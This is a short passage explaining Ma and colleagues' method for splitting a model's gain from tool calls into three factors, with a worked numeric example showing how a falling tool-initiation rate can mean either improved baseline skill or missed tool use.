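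Ma and colleagues offer a way to tell these cases apart within a run. They split the gain from tool calls into three factors: the share of questions the model fails without the tool, how often it calls the tool on those questions, and how often those calls lead to the right answer. Suppose these are 50%, 40% and 25%, for a gain of 5 points. If the model improves until it fails only 30% of questions without the tool, the gain falls to 3 points, but its tool use is no worse. If it still fails 50% but now calls the tool on only 5% of them, the gain falls to 0.6 points because the model misses questions it could have answered with the tool. The overall tool-initiation rate can fall in both cases.
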